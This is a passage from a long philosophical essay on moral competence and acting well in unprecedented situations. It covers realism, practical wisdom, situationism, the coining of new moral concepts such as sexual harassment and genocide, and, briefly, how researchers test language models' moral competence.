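All of this assumes that there are right answers, and philosophers disagree about what makes them right. Moral realists hold that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, one side is mistaken about John's hook, and acting well in a new situation means acting on a fact that everybody may have missed. This makes it hard to explain why our moral competence should be reliable. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection favoured whatever attitudes helped our ancestors to leave descendants, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if these matched independent moral facts. She took this as a reason to reject realism. Realists can answer that people have corrected many inherited attitudes by reflection. But a society that misjudges a new moral problem may never get a sign of its mistake, as engineers do when they misjudge a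 new material and the bridge falls down.

Constructivists think that the right principles are those people would accept under suitable conditions, for example if they had to choose fairly and without knowing their own place in society. Acting well in a new situation means following principles that would pass this test, so people who can apply the test already have what they need to find the answer. On this view, the fishermen should ask what they could all agree to. Critics object that if people under those conditions accepted cruelty for fun, constructivists would have to call it right. Constructivists can reply that no acceptable test would have this result, but then they seem to be judging the test by a standard they already had.

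The gap between competence and correctness also narrows if morality depends on sentiment. In a passage that Mahlmann uses as an epigraph, Hume writes that someone who calls a man vicious must leave his "private and particular situation" and take up a point of view he shares with others. If an act is right because people would approve of it from that point of view, then human competence largely determines morality, much as speakers' competence determines English. Mistakes then come from bias or ignorance of the facts, and ignorance is normal in an unprecedented situation. The committee can't know who will be living above the waste in ten thousand years, or whether they will be able to read the warning signs.

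Greene writes that when moral intuitions conflict, they must be wrong at least half the time. This doesn't follow even for a realist, since if the majority is right about the new hook, fewer than half of the answers are wrong. Relativists hold that acts are right or wrong only relative to a moral framework, such as a community's informal agreements. On this view, two villages with different agreements about fishing could both be right. If a village's agreements don't cover the new hook, there may be no right answer until the villagers settle on one.

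On this view, the first Athenian to condemn slavery was mistaken by Athenian standards, unless those standards already implied that slavery was wrong and nobody had yet noticed.

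## Does being able to judge a new situation make someone able to act well in it?

Even if the first Athenian to condemn slavery was right, he still had to decide what to do. He could free any slaves he owned, hide a neighbour's, or speak in the assembly and be laughed at, and he could not work out which to do just from his judgment that slavery was wrong.

People can also act well in a situation they judge badly. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, and he sets off in a canoe to turn him in. Two men hunting for runaways ask Huck whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck finds that he can't give Jim up, and says the man is white. He then begs them to help tow the raft ashore, claiming that his father is on it and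 sick. The men suspect smallpox and keep away. Afterwards Huck thinks he has done wrong.

### Understanding a sentence and finding one to say

Understanding a sentence and coming up with one draw on the same knowledge of English, but they are different tasks. A listener works out the structure of words already given, while a speaker starts with a situation and has to find something worth saying. Chomsky's theory of competence describes the knowledge both tasks use, and he has long held that it doesn't explain what he calls the creative aspect of language use.

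In *The Creative Aspect of Language Use and the Implications for Linguistic Science*, Asoulin (2013) traces this idea to Descartes and describes two features of ordinary speech besides its unlimited variety. No particular stimulus controls what people say. Someone can, for example, start talking about elephants when none are in sight. Yet what people say usually suits the circumstances, and others recognise that it does. Chomsky calls such speech "appropriate to circumstances but uncaused".

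Asoulin concludes that linguists can study the mechanisms that make speech possible, but shouldn't expect a science of how people use them. One reason is that almost any fact about the world may affect how people use and understand a sentence. Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor made this point in 1963 with the questions "Should we take the lion back to the zoo?" and "Should we take the bus back to the zoo?" Listeners need to know about lions and buses, not just grammar, to understand that the lion would be staying at the zoo and the bus wouldn't.

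Mikhail's theory is about how people make moral judgments of actions, and he doesn't claim to explain how they come to perform them. Prinz, otherwise a critic of the linguistic analogy, likes that it separates judging from acting, because people can behave admirably without being able to judge that they have. But this means that the analogy, as its defenders have developed it, is a theory of judging and not of acting.

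Some linguists have wanted a wider notion of competence. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Example of problem of contextual appropriateness of certain utterances*, a father describes giving an order to his nine-year-old son, who answered with a phrase he had picked up from a friend. The phrase was grammatical but didn't work as a refusal. Sociolinguists call what the boy lacked communicative competence, the knowledge of what to say to whom and when. Acting well in a new situation seems closer to this than to grammar.

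### A cake with nuts in it

*Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, a study of quick and slow moral judgements, includes a story about a woman called Emily. She has baked a birthday cake for her son to share with his class, and one child is allergic to nuts. Just before serving it, she realises that it contains nuts. With a few details added, acting well takes her through four steps:

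1. She has to notice the problem. The nuts are in the marzipan, so she must remember that marzipan is made from almonds, and that one of the children can't eat them.
2. She has to think of something to do. At first she sees two options, which are to give the allergic child a biscuit while the others have cake, or to take the cake away and disappoint everyone. Then she remembers a tub of ice cream in the staff freezer. She could put the candles in that.
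3. She has to choose. The biscuit would leave one child out, and crumbs might still reach him. The ice cream is better if the label shows that it's free of nuts.
4. She has to carry out her choice. The children have already started singing. She must stop them, admit her mistake to the teacher, and avoid making the allergic boy feel that he has spoilt the party.

A moral grammar could help Emily with the third step by forbidding her to serve the cake and keep quiet. It would permit taking the cake away, and it would permit the ice cream too, but it wouldn't make her think of the ice cream. The experiments on trolleys, fishing hooks and blue houses also begin at the third step, because the researchers describe the situation and supply the options.

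### Noticing

John Darley and Daniel Batson studied the first step in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973). They asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. Some were to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded man whom two religious officials have passed by. The others were to talk about jobs for seminary graduates. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

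Five of the eight students who had plenty of time offered some help, compared with ten of the 22 who had to go straight over and one of the ten who believed they were already late. Among those preparing to talk about the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. This difference was not statistically significant, but with only 40 students the researchers could easily have missed a real effect.

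Some of the hurried students said later that they hadn't seen the scene as calling for a decision. Others seemed to have decided not to stop, and arrived looking anxious. They also had a reason to hurry, since someone was waiting for them. So the students failed to stop for different reasons. Some failed at the first step because they didn't see that they had a decision to make, and a better theory of what one owes to strangers would not have helped them.

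### What comes to mind

People can consider only a few of the endless things they could do. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviewed research on how people narrow these options down, and found that the actions they consider by default are likely and generally valuable. In an experiment from *What Comes to Mind?*, people gave the first number they thought of for everyday things, such as the hours of television a person could watch in a day. Their answers tended to fall between what people considered average and what they considered ideal.

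Morality appears to be part of this filter. In 2017 Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman told people about someone with a problem and asked whether various solutions were possible. People rarely called an immoral or irrational solution impossible when they had time to reflect, but they did so almost 40% of the time when they had to answer quickly, according to TheScienceBreaker's *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible*. Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that thinking this way is practical because it keeps people from spending time on things they shouldn't do anyway.

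Failing to consider some options is usually an advantage. *If Veganism Is Not a Choice*, an article on animal ethics, observes that people planning their free time don't consider burning parked cars, and nobody thinks this shows a lack of imagination. But the article also cites the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch's point that we can choose only within the world we can see. Someone who has never seen a meal without meat as a real option won't choose one, however skilled they are at weighing options.

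The filter may also remove ideas that are good but unusual. In the study that includes Emily's story, 584 people judged whether 240 actions were permissible. Those who had about a second and a half to answer were more likely to reject improbable, irrational and impossible actions. One of the irrational actions was postponing the party for a month, which is silly but not immoral. Haste may therefore make people mistake odd ideas for wrong ones. The participants were given a list of actions, though, so the results show how people screen options and only indirectly how they find them.

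In *Generation and Choice Rely on Distinct Forms of Value*, Morris and colleagues ran nine experiments with 3,972 participants on how people come up with options. The options that came to mind were ones that had been valuable in the past, even when that value was irrelevant to the task. People then compared these few options by what the task required. A woman deciding what food to take on a long walk might first think of the lasagne she makes well, and then realise it would be hard to carry.

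A person's judgement can adapt to what is new about a situation, but the options they are judging come largely from situations they already know. They could therefore evaluate every option they think of correctly and still do something mediocre, because the best option never occurred to them.

The ideas that occur to someone also affect what others think of them. *Inverse option generation* investigated whether people expect others to think of options they value, and so treat an unusual suggestion as a sign of the speaker's values. If so, they may think less of Emily for first thinking of lying about the nuts, even if she dismisses the idea at once.

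### Choosing when it counts

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets compared what people say they would do with what they do. They showed 192 people two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. Participants were told that the five mice would get a painful but non-lethal electric shock unless they pressed a button, which would send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse was shocked, but the participants didn't know that. Of those facing real mice, 84% pressed the button. Another 83 people only read about the choice, and 66% of them said they would press it.

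The participants had also answered a set of ordinary trolley dilemmas. Their answers did not predict whether they would press the button, though they did predict some of what people thought and felt about the decision. Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene replied the following year that judging trolley dilemmas by whether they predict behaviour misunderstands what they are best at, which is revealing how people think. That is a fair defence, but it means that a theory built on the dilemmas need not explain how people act. A shock to a mouse is also very different from a death on a railway line, so one experiment can't show that hypothetical judgements never predict behaviour.

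Someone may sincerely choose to act and still not do it. The psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006) reviewed 94 tests of a simple remedy: planning in the form "If X happens, I will do Y." People who did this were better at achieving their goals, by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. The goals were mostly not moral ones, but the method would suit someone who intends to speak up the next time a colleague mocks the trainee. It's less useful in an unprecedented situation, because nobody can specify X beforehand.

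### Practical wisdom

Aristotle called the ability that connects good judgement to good action *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he defines it as the capacity to deliberate well about what is good for oneself, meaning the good life in general and not just health or strength. He distinguishes it from understanding, which people use only to judge what should be done, whereas they use practical wisdom to direct action. He denies that someone who judges correctly but then gives in to temptation is practically wise, and compares such a person to a city that has good laws but never applies them.

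Swartwood (2022), in *Philosophical Foundations for the Study of Wisdom*, similarly argues that people who give inspiring advice but routinely blunder in their own lives may be wise in some sense but lack practical wisdom, just as someone who never wins a game of chess is not a chess expert. One of his examples is Maryam, a teacher who suspects that her friend's three-year-old is autistic. An early assessment could help the boy a great deal, but the friend distrusts psychologists and has made clear that she doesn't want Maryam's opinion. Even if Maryam decides that she ought to say something, she still has to find words her friend can bear to hear and a moment when her friend might listen.

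Acting well also depends on who is acting. De Caro, Navarini and Vaccarezza (2024), in *Why Practical Wisdom Cannot be Eliminated*, point out that an act that would be courageous for an expert firefighter may be wrong for a passer-by at the same fire. The passer-by therefore needs to know what she is able to do as well as what the situation requires.

### Is virtue a skill?

Aristotle thought that practical wisdom takes experience, which is why young people can be good at geometry but not yet wise. In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), Julia Annas offers an account of how experience of old situations prepares someone for new ones. She argues that virtues develop in the way practical skills do, and she distinguishes skill from routine. Someone who drives the same route to work every day may do it without thinking, and may find herself on that route when she meant to go elsewhere. A good pianist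 plays just as fluently but still responds to the music and the audience. According to Annas, learners acquire such a skill by trying to understand why their teacher does things a certain way, and by wanting to improve rather than just copy.

An apprentice electrician who has only memorised how his teacher wired one house will be lost in a house with a different layout, but one who knows what each wire is for will manage. If virtue is like the second apprentice's skill, it can be generative without a moral grammar, and it covers acting as well as judging.

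Matt Stichter also compares virtue to skill in *The Skillfulness of Virtue* (2018), but relies more on psychological research into how people set goals, monitor their progress and keep going when tempted to stop. His version is more helpful on the fourth step. It is less clear how either version helps someone who gets no feedback. A pianist can hear a wrong note, but Maryam may never learn whether her friend stopped calling because of what she said or how she said it.

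Aristotle saw a difference between virtue and skill. A pianist who plays a wrong note on purpose is no worse a pianist, and is better than one who can't help it. But a man who is cruel on purpose doesn't thereby show that he could be kind if he chose. Virtue, unlike skill, includes caring about the right things. Defenders of the comparison can reply that virtue is a skill plus a commitment to using it, but they then have to explain the commitment separately.

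### One ability or several?

Practical wisdom is supposed to pick out what matters in a situation, settle conflicts between virtues such as honesty and loyalty, find good ways to achieve one's aims, and keep emotions in proportion. In 2021 the philosopher Christian Miller argued that these tasks are too varied for a single trait, and that philosophers should consider dropping the concept. The psychologist Daniel Lapsley similarly argued that year that the concept is superfluous if psychology can already explain what practical wisdom is supposed to do. He compared it to the ether, the substance that physicists once believed carried light.

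De Caro, Navarini and Vaccarezza think it is wrong to compare practical wisdom to the ether, which physicists discovered did not exist. Explaining practical wisdom in psychological terms would not show that it doesn't exist, just as discovering that water is H₂O did not show that there was no water. They also doubt that psychologists could translate the concept fully into their own terms, because every standard definition of practical wisdom refers to how people ought to live. On their view, practical wisdom is a single form of ethical expertise, and someone who has it thereby has the virtues.

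In *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking* (2021), Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues also argue that practical wisdom is a single ability, which integrates a person's moral aims, emotions and reasoning. They argue this partly because reasoning alone predicts conduct poorly. In 1980 the psychologist Augusto Blasi found only a low correlation between people's stage of moral reasoning, as Kohlberg had measured it, and what they did. Kristjánsson and colleagues believe that practical wisdom could help fill this gap because it includes motivation, but they describe their work as an interim report.

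A definition can't settle whether practical wisdom is one ability or several. If it is one, people who are unusually good at noticing moral problems should also tend to be good at finding options and carrying out their choices. If it is several, many people should, like Swartwood's adviser, excel at one step and fail at another. Blasi's low correlation suggests that how people judge and how they act can differ considerably, but it doesn't show whether skills at the other steps are related.

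### Does anyone have a stable character?

A more radical criticism is that people don't have virtues of the kind Aristotle described. Harman argued in 1999 that there may be no such thing as character, and John Doris defended a more moderate version of this view, known as situationism, in *Lack of Character* (2002). Both rely on experiments in which small differences in the situation had large effects on behaviour, including the one with the hurried students. In another, from 1972, Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a coin in the return slot of some public telephones. When a woman then dropped her papers nearby, 14 of the 16 people who had found a coin helped her, compared with one of the 25 who had not. Later researchers failed to reproduce this result, so it is weak evidence.

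In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. A child's honesty in one kind of test correlated only weakly with the same child's honesty in another, at about 0.23 on average. Doris concludes that people have at most local traits, such as honesty in spelling tests, rather than general honesty.

If he is right, good conduct is hardly generative. A collection of local traits would be like a memorised list of sentences, and we would have no reason to expect a person who is honest in spelling tests to be honest in a situation nobody has faced before.

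But two single tests can correlate weakly even when averages over many tests correlate strongly. If tests have an average correlation r with one another, the average of k tests should have a correlation of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) with the average of another k. For r = 0.23 and nine tests, this is 2.07 / 2.84, or about 0.73. So we can predict fairly well which children will cheat most over a year, even though we can't reliably predict whether a child will cheat on a given day. This gives some support to the idea of character, but it is less useful to someone who has to rely on a particular person in a single emergency.

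Gopal Sreenivasan raised another objection in 2002, which is that we can't test whether someone is honest without knowing how they see the situation. One of Hartshorne and May's tests gave children the chance to take some loose change, and a child who pocketed it may not have regarded this as stealing.

Defenders of Aristotle also reply that he never thought virtue was common, so experiments in which most people behave badly don't undermine his view. Doris can accept this and still ask what use the ideal is to people who aren't virtuous. He recommends that people pay more attention to choosing their situations. If a married man's attractive colleague invites him to dinner while his wife is away, he should decline rather than trust his character to keep him faithful. This is good advice when the danger is familiar, but in an unprecedented situation people often don't know beforehand what will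 put pressure on them.

### Missing competence or poor performance?

One could say that the hurried students were morally competent but performed badly. They would presumably have agreed that one should help a man who may be ill. Like readers who get lost in the sentence about the mayor's clerk, they did better without a pressure that had nothing to do with their principles. *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law* criticizes psychologists who claim to study moral competence but often study this kind of interference, such as the effect of smells on moral judgement. This criticism is reasonable for judging, because a bad smell has no bearing on whether an act is wrong, and a theory of moral knowledge can ignore it.

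Competence is harder to separate from performance in moral action than in language. Linguists can assign attention and motive to performance because someone who knows English but can't be bothered to speak it still knows English. Being kind, however, takes motive as well as knowledge, so someone who knows what kindness requires but can't be bothered to do it isn't kind. Similarly, saying you knew the right spelling makes a misspelling less embarrassing, while saying you knew a betrayal was wrong makes it worse.

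Moral agents also have to cope with pressure. Suppose an interpreter translates perfectly when each speaker pauses for a minute but gets lost when they don't. We wouldn't call her a competent simultaneous interpreter who has trouble with performance. People often need help when others are in a hurry, so being able to notice them then seems to be part of competence in acting well.

A theorist can still define "moral competence" as only the ability to judge, and treat everything else as performance. But *Morality, Cognition and the Language Analogy* observes that moral knowledge seems to matter especially as a guide to behaviour, and on this narrow definition a perfectly competent person might never do anything good.

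The wider definition still allows for performance errors. If the staff freezer is locked, or the label on the ice cream is wrong, Emily may fail through no defect of her own. Even a failure to notice the marzipan might be a single lapse after a sleepless night. Darley and Batson saw each student only once, so they could not distinguish such a lapse from a lasting inability to notice other people's needs when late. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to observe the same people many times in new situations, with and without time pressure.

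## What happens when existing moral concepts do not fit the situation?

Emily already had the concepts she needed to judge what to do about the cake, but Carmita Wood lacked a concept for what had happened to her at work. In 1974 she quit her job at Cornell University after eight years because a physicist there kept pressing himself against her and had once cornered her in a lift and kissed her. When she claimed unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had left. She didn't know what to call his behaviour, so she answered that her reasons were personal, and her claim failed. The philosopher Miranda Fricker retells the story in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007).

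Existing moral concepts can fail to fit even a very old kind of situation. The physicist's behaviour was not new in 1974, but existing moral concepts did not describe it adequately.

### Following rules and changing them

In *Current Issues in Linguistic Theory* (1964), Chomsky distinguished rule-governed creativity, which produces new sentences using a language's existing rules, from rule-changing creativity, which alters the rules. For example, Shakespeare's contemporaries could ask "Know you the way?", but English speakers now have to ask "Do you know the way?" No speaker in 1600 could have derived the modern rule from the old one.

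When Chomsky calls ordinary language use creative in *Persistent Topics in Linguistic Theory*, he means the rule-governed creativity that his theory is about. Sampson objects in *The Linguistics Delusion* that this makes language creative only in the way that doing sums is, and a pupil's new sum adds nothing to arithmetic. Descartes meant something more and, as Asoulin notes, took people's capacity to innovate as a sign that they have minds.

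A moral agent with only rule-governed creativity would have had to judge Wood's case using the concepts she already had. She might have called it flirting, bad manners or, at worst, assault, but each of these leaves out something important. She needed to change her concepts without abandoning them.

Language has intermediate cases too. In *What, If Anything, Is Linguistic Creativity?*, Bergs (2019) argues that phrases built on a familiar template, such as "grey is the new black", and words used in patterns they don't normally fit, such as "she sneezed the napkin off the table", are both largely rule-governed, though to different degrees. He finds pure innovation only in outright aberrations and concludes that the two kinds of creativity form a gradient. *Playing by/with the rules* adds that languages sometimes allow departures from their own norms, as long as people can still understand what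 is said.

New moral concepts also have to be intelligible to people who have only the old ones. "Sexism", for example, dates from the 1960s, when Caroline Bird and Pauline Leet modelled it on "racism". But being intelligible doesn't make a concept good. Slaveholders easily understood "drapetomania", a supposed disease that made enslaved people escape. The American doctor Samuel Cartwright coined the name in 1851 from the Greek for "runaway" and "madness".

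### Naming a wrong

In 1975 Wood and other women in Ithaca, New York, were planning to speak publicly about such treatment and needed a name for it. They considered "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job". In a symposium in Syndicate, the philosopher Linh Mac explains that they preferred "sexual harassment" because it better captured "a whole range of subtle and unsubtle persistent behaviors".

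The women already knew that it was wrong to humiliate people or abuse power over them, and they could speak of "unwanted kisses". The new concept of sexual harassment grouped together acts that could look trivial or unrelated on their own, and treated them as a single wrong that many women suffered at work. Mac suggests that it also shifted the focus from how a woman feels about someone's behaviour, which is what "unwanted sexual attention" describes, to what he is doing to her.

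Fricker calls Wood's predicament hermeneutical injustice. It occurs when a gap in a society's shared means of interpretation puts some people at an unfair disadvantage in understanding their own experience or explaining it to others. The physicist also lacked the concept, but this did not disadvantage him. Fricker thinks such gaps persist because the people they harm have little part in the professions that shape shared concepts, such as law, politics and journalism.

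Mac cites Rebecca Mason and José Medina as critics of Fricker, and warns against exaggerating how far victims fail to understand what is happening to them. Wood understood enough to leave her job, and may have lacked mainly a description that the benefits office would accept. Mac also distinguishes people who can't think of an existing word that fits from people who need a word that nobody has invented. The two situations can feel the same, so a competent agent may have to ask other people before she knows whether she needs a new concept.

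The Polish jurist Raphael Lemkin spent years developing the concept of genocide. In 1933 he proposed, without success, making the destruction of racial, religious or social groups an international crime. He coined the word "genocide" in 1942, according to the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2025), an interview with the philosopher Matthew Congdon. People already condemned mass murder, but Lemkin's concept made the group itself a victim. Under the United Nations convention of 1948, moving children by force from one group to another is genocide if the aim is to destroy their group, even if nobody dies.

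People can also criticise the boundaries of a new concept. The Genocide Convention protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups, but not political ones. The drafters dropped political groups after several governments objected to including them. Someone who understands why it is wrong to destroy a people can ask whether there is a good reason for this omission, or whether it merely suited those governments.

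A simpler test is whether a concept fits what the people it describes say about their own experience. "Drapetomania" fails because people who escaped from slavery could explain that they wanted to be free, and Cartwright's diagnosis made sense only to someone who ignored them. The women who came to speak in Ithaca did recognise their experience in "sexual harassment". Such recognition is good evidence for a concept, but not proof, because people can also recognise themselves in a description that is flattering but wrong.

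### Deciding who is dead

For most of history, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped within minutes of one another, so nobody had to decide which of them mattered most. Ventilators changed this by separating them, and in 1959 the French neurologists Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described patients in a state "beyond coma", whose hearts still beat although their brains had stopped working. In December 1967 surgeons in Cape Town performed the first human-to-human heart transplant, which made it urgent to know when surgeons could take an organ.

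The following year a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating irreversible coma of this kind as death. Its two reasons were that such patients were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and that the old criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs. Neither reason bears on whether the patient is dead. The philosopher Hans Jonas objected that the need for organs should have no influence on the definition of death.

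In 1981 a US presidential commission gave a better reason for the brain-death criterion, arguing that the brain integrates the body's functions and that without it there is only a collection of organs. But in 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon described bodies that had survived for months or years after a diagnosis of brain death and could heal wounds and fight infections. In 2008 the President's Council on Bioethics accepted that the integration argument had failed. Most of its members kept the criterion but now argued that an organism with no consciousness and no drive to breathe has stopped doing the basic work of staying alive.

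Changing the justification to save the conclusion looks suspicious, although people can be right before they know why. We can also check whether the new concept supports the practices that depended on the old one. For example, when a person is dead, doctors may stop treatment and the family may bury the body. Most people would stop the ventilator when the brain has permanently stopped working, but hardly anyone would bury a body with a beating heart.

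In 1997, the doctor Robert Truog proposed keeping the concept of death and changing the rule that donors of vital organs must be dead. Surgeons could then take organs from some patients who had permanently lost consciousness or were about to die, if the patient or family had consented. People can therefore revise either a concept or a rule when the two no longer work together.

### Reasoning from precedent

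Casuistry is a method of extending old concepts in small steps by comparing a new case with settled ones. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), after working with a US commission on the ethics of research with human subjects. They noticed that its members usually agreed about particular kinds of research but gave incompatible reasons.

A casuist begins with a paradigm, a case so clear that hardly anyone disputes the verdict. The paradigm creates a presumption about similar cases, which the casuist examines from the most similar to the least. For each one, she asks whether a difference in the circumstances is enough to overturn the presumption.

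Jonsen and Toulmin's best example is usury. Medieval theologians condemned charging interest, and their paradigm case was a rich man who profits from a neighbour's desperate need. Later writers considered a merchant who lends money he would otherwise have invested. If he charges only for the profit he has given up, he isn't exploiting anybody's need, so the original reason for condemning interest doesn't apply to him.

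American courts used a similar method to extend the law on discrimination. In 1971 an appeals court accepted that an employer could discriminate against a worker by creating an atmosphere of ethnic hostility, even without sacking her or cutting her pay. In 1986 the Supreme Court relied on that precedent when it ruled that a sexually hostile workplace could be discrimination too. The method is controlled because critics could examine the comparison between ethnic and sexual hostility and argue that it was flawed.

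Casuistry is less helpful when a case resembles two paradigms. The patient on the ventilator is like a corpse, because he will never wake, and like a sleeper, because he is warm and his heart is beating. The method requires people to consider both resemblances but gives them no way to decide which matters more. A long series of small steps can also lead to a conclusion nobody would have accepted at the start. Blaise Pascal made this kind of complaint in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), which mocked Jesuit casuists for finding an excuse for almost any sin. A society's paradigms may also be wrong. Courts in the American South had many precedents that treated enslaved people as property, and could carefully extend them to new cases.

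### When the paradigms are gone

In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear describes how the paradigms of the Crow, a people of the northern Plains, stopped applying. A Crow warrior could plant a stick in the ground during a battle and refuse to retreat beyond it, which was one of their clearest examples of courage. By the mid-1880s the buffalo had gone, the Crow were living on a reservation, and the US government had forbidden them to fight other tribes, so planting a stick in the ground no longer counted as brave.

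The Crow chief, Plenty Coups, said of the time after the buffalo disappeared, "After this nothing happened." Lear suggests that the Crow had lost the concepts by which an event could matter, though he does not insist that the chief meant this. They could not judge their new life against the old paradigms, because nobody could perform the acts those paradigms described.

As a boy, Plenty Coups dreamed that the buffalo vanished and that a storm destroyed a forest, leaving only the tree where the chickadee lived. Tribal elders took this to mean that their way of life would end, and that they should imitate the chickadee, a bird they admired for listening and learning from others. He later followed this advice by cooperating with the US government, negotiating for Crow land and urging young people to go to school. Lear calls his attitude radical hope, which is hope for a good future that one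 doesn't yet have the concepts to describe.

On Lear's account, Plenty Coups kept a more general idea of courage, roughly facing real dangers well for the sake of something worthwhile. He also relied on Crow traditions about dreams and the chickadee. The acts that counted as courageous changed, and could now include going to Washington to argue with senators.

It is hard to show that this was a good extension of the concept. Lear contrasts it with the Ghost Dance, a religious movement whose followers expected the buffalo and the dead to return, and which he regards as wishful thinking. But a sceptic could reply that the government wanted Crow land and would have been glad for the Crow to think cooperation brave. The Crow kept part of their land and lost most of it, which supports neither side very strongly. Stronger evidence in its favour is that the new ideal was hard to live up to, and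 that those who adopted it could give reasons for it in terms the old warriors would have understood.

### Uncovering or making?

The people who named sexual harassment might have discovered a wrong that already existed, or partly created it by naming it. Michele Moody-Adams thinks that people could always, in principle, have used concepts such as justice, equality and dignity to condemn the subordination of women, but that they misinterpreted these concepts or failed to act on them. On this view, the women in Ithaca uncovered a wrong that competent people already had the means to understand.

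In *Moral Articulation* (2024), Congdon rejects what he calls the immutability thesis, the assumption that an objective morality must rest on something that never changes historically. He thinks people who articulate a moral experience try to be faithful to it but also transform it. What counts as a good human life depends on what human beings are like, and they change partly because they find new ways to describe themselves. His examples include the lovers Maurice and Clive in E. M. Forster's novel *Maurice*, who struggle to find words for their relationship. In Syndicate, Kristina Gehrman adds that finding those words lets them do new things, such as writing a love letter or being faithful to each other.

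The two views are closer than they seem. Congdon accepts that suffering and humiliation can exist before anyone has a name for them, and can justify moral criticism. Both sides can therefore say that the physicist wronged Wood. Both can also say that a manager who ignores a complaint of sexual harassment today breaks a duty that no manager had in 1950, when nobody could yet make such a complaint. Moody-Adams could explain this new duty by an old principle of fairness, much as an old duty to obey the law explains why we must obey a new law. To refute her, Congdon would need a new moral fact that no older principle explains.

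Mark Hopwood raises a different problem for Congdon. If human nature changes, we seem to need a standard outside human nature to judge whether the change is for the better. Hopwood finds one in Iris Murdoch's idea of a Good that no definition can capture. Congdon replies that this idea either gives no guidance in particular cases or is itself a moral commitment that never changes. This is a difficulty for Hopwood, but Congdon's reply doesn't provide another standard for judging the change.

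Gehrman doubts that people can recognise moral progress even when they make it. Some critics of same-sex marriage think that marriage oppresses women and that extending it spreads the harm. She argues that nobody could find out whether these critics were right until same-sex couples had married, and by then it was too late to undo the change. Congdon agrees that people can articulate their experience wrongly and then reshape their lives to fit a bad concept. So people can test some new concepts only by living with them.

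The dispute affects how much one person could work out alone. If Moody-Adams is right, a sufficiently thoughtful person in 1900 could have worked out what was wrong with sexual harassment without help, but if Congdon is right, they could not have worked out all of it because part of the answer did not exist yet.

Hardly anyone has done such work alone. Wood needed to hear that other women had been through the same thing. Lemkin coined the word "genocide" himself, but governments had to make it a crime, which they did 15 years after his first proposal. A boy had the dream about the chickadee, and his elders interpreted it. Chomsky's idealised speaker-listener belongs to a completely homogeneous speech community. This simplification is useful for studying how people apply a shared grammar, but it leaves out the differences in experience that lead people to notice when a shared concept is inadequate.

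Individual competence still matters, because somebody has to sense that the existing words are wrong, and others have to understand the new word from a few examples. They can then apply it much more quickly than anyone could have invented it. For example, people who had learned about sexual harassment in offices could soon recognise it in schools and armies.

People in a conceptually new situation often have to act before anyone has the right concept. A doctor with a patient on a ventilator in 1960 could not wait for the 1981 commission's definition of death. But she could see that calling him "alive" or "dead" would not settle what to do, ask the family what he would have wanted, and put off any step she could not reverse.

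## Do language models show moral competence in situations their training did not cover?

Nobody can say exactly how new her first patient on a ventilator was to that doctor, because nobody could list everything that had prepared her. It is easier to find out how new a case is to a language model. Its training texts are vast but finite, and some developers publish them. Researchers can also write cases that did not exist when the training ended. They can test the same model on a hundred slightly different versions of a case, whereas Darley and Batson saw each seminary student only once.

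A language model that judges new cases well would show that a finite system can learn to do so from examples, although people may do it differently. But morally relevant features that are new to a model are hard to find. Its training text includes discussions of secrets, promises and brain death, so a secret would not be new to it, as it was to the girl with her first one. Most of the tests therefore combine familiar features in new ways.

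### The facsimile problem

In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in Nature. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, they start from Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. They adapt it by defining moral performance as giving morally appropriate answers, and moral competence as giving those answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Chomsky was mainly concerned with speakers who know more than their performance shows, whereas the worry about language models is that they know less than their good performance suggests.

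A model may have read thousands of discussions of the footbridge case. If it answers well, it may be responding to what matters in the case or repeating what people usually write about such cases. Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling these apart the facsimile problem. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains that nothing in the design of language models guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in the answer. The person who memorised 3,528 sentences of the toy grammar posed the same problem, and the solution was to test them with a sentence that wasn't on the list.

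Haas and colleagues therefore propose adversarial tests, in which imitation should lead to the wrong answer. UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed their co-author Joshua May, mentions an example about artificial insemination and a father who is also a half-brother. In a case of this kind, a man might donate sperm so that his infertile son and the son's wife can have a baby. The son would be both the baby's father and its half-brother. No relatives have had sex with each other, so a model that condemns this as incest is probably reacting to words that suggest incest.

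The tests should also change one detail at a time. Some changes should affect the verdict, such as whether a lie is part of planning a surprise party, and others should not, such as the day someone tells it. Researchers need both kinds because a model that called everything permissible would pass a test that used only irrelevant changes. They also need to vary the format, since models have given opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question.

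Earlier tests seldom did this. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers and found that most checked whether models agreed with human verdicts on carefully prepared cases. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that researchers have mostly compared models' values with people's and paid little attention to whether models can apply moral principles correctly.

### Finding what matters among the details

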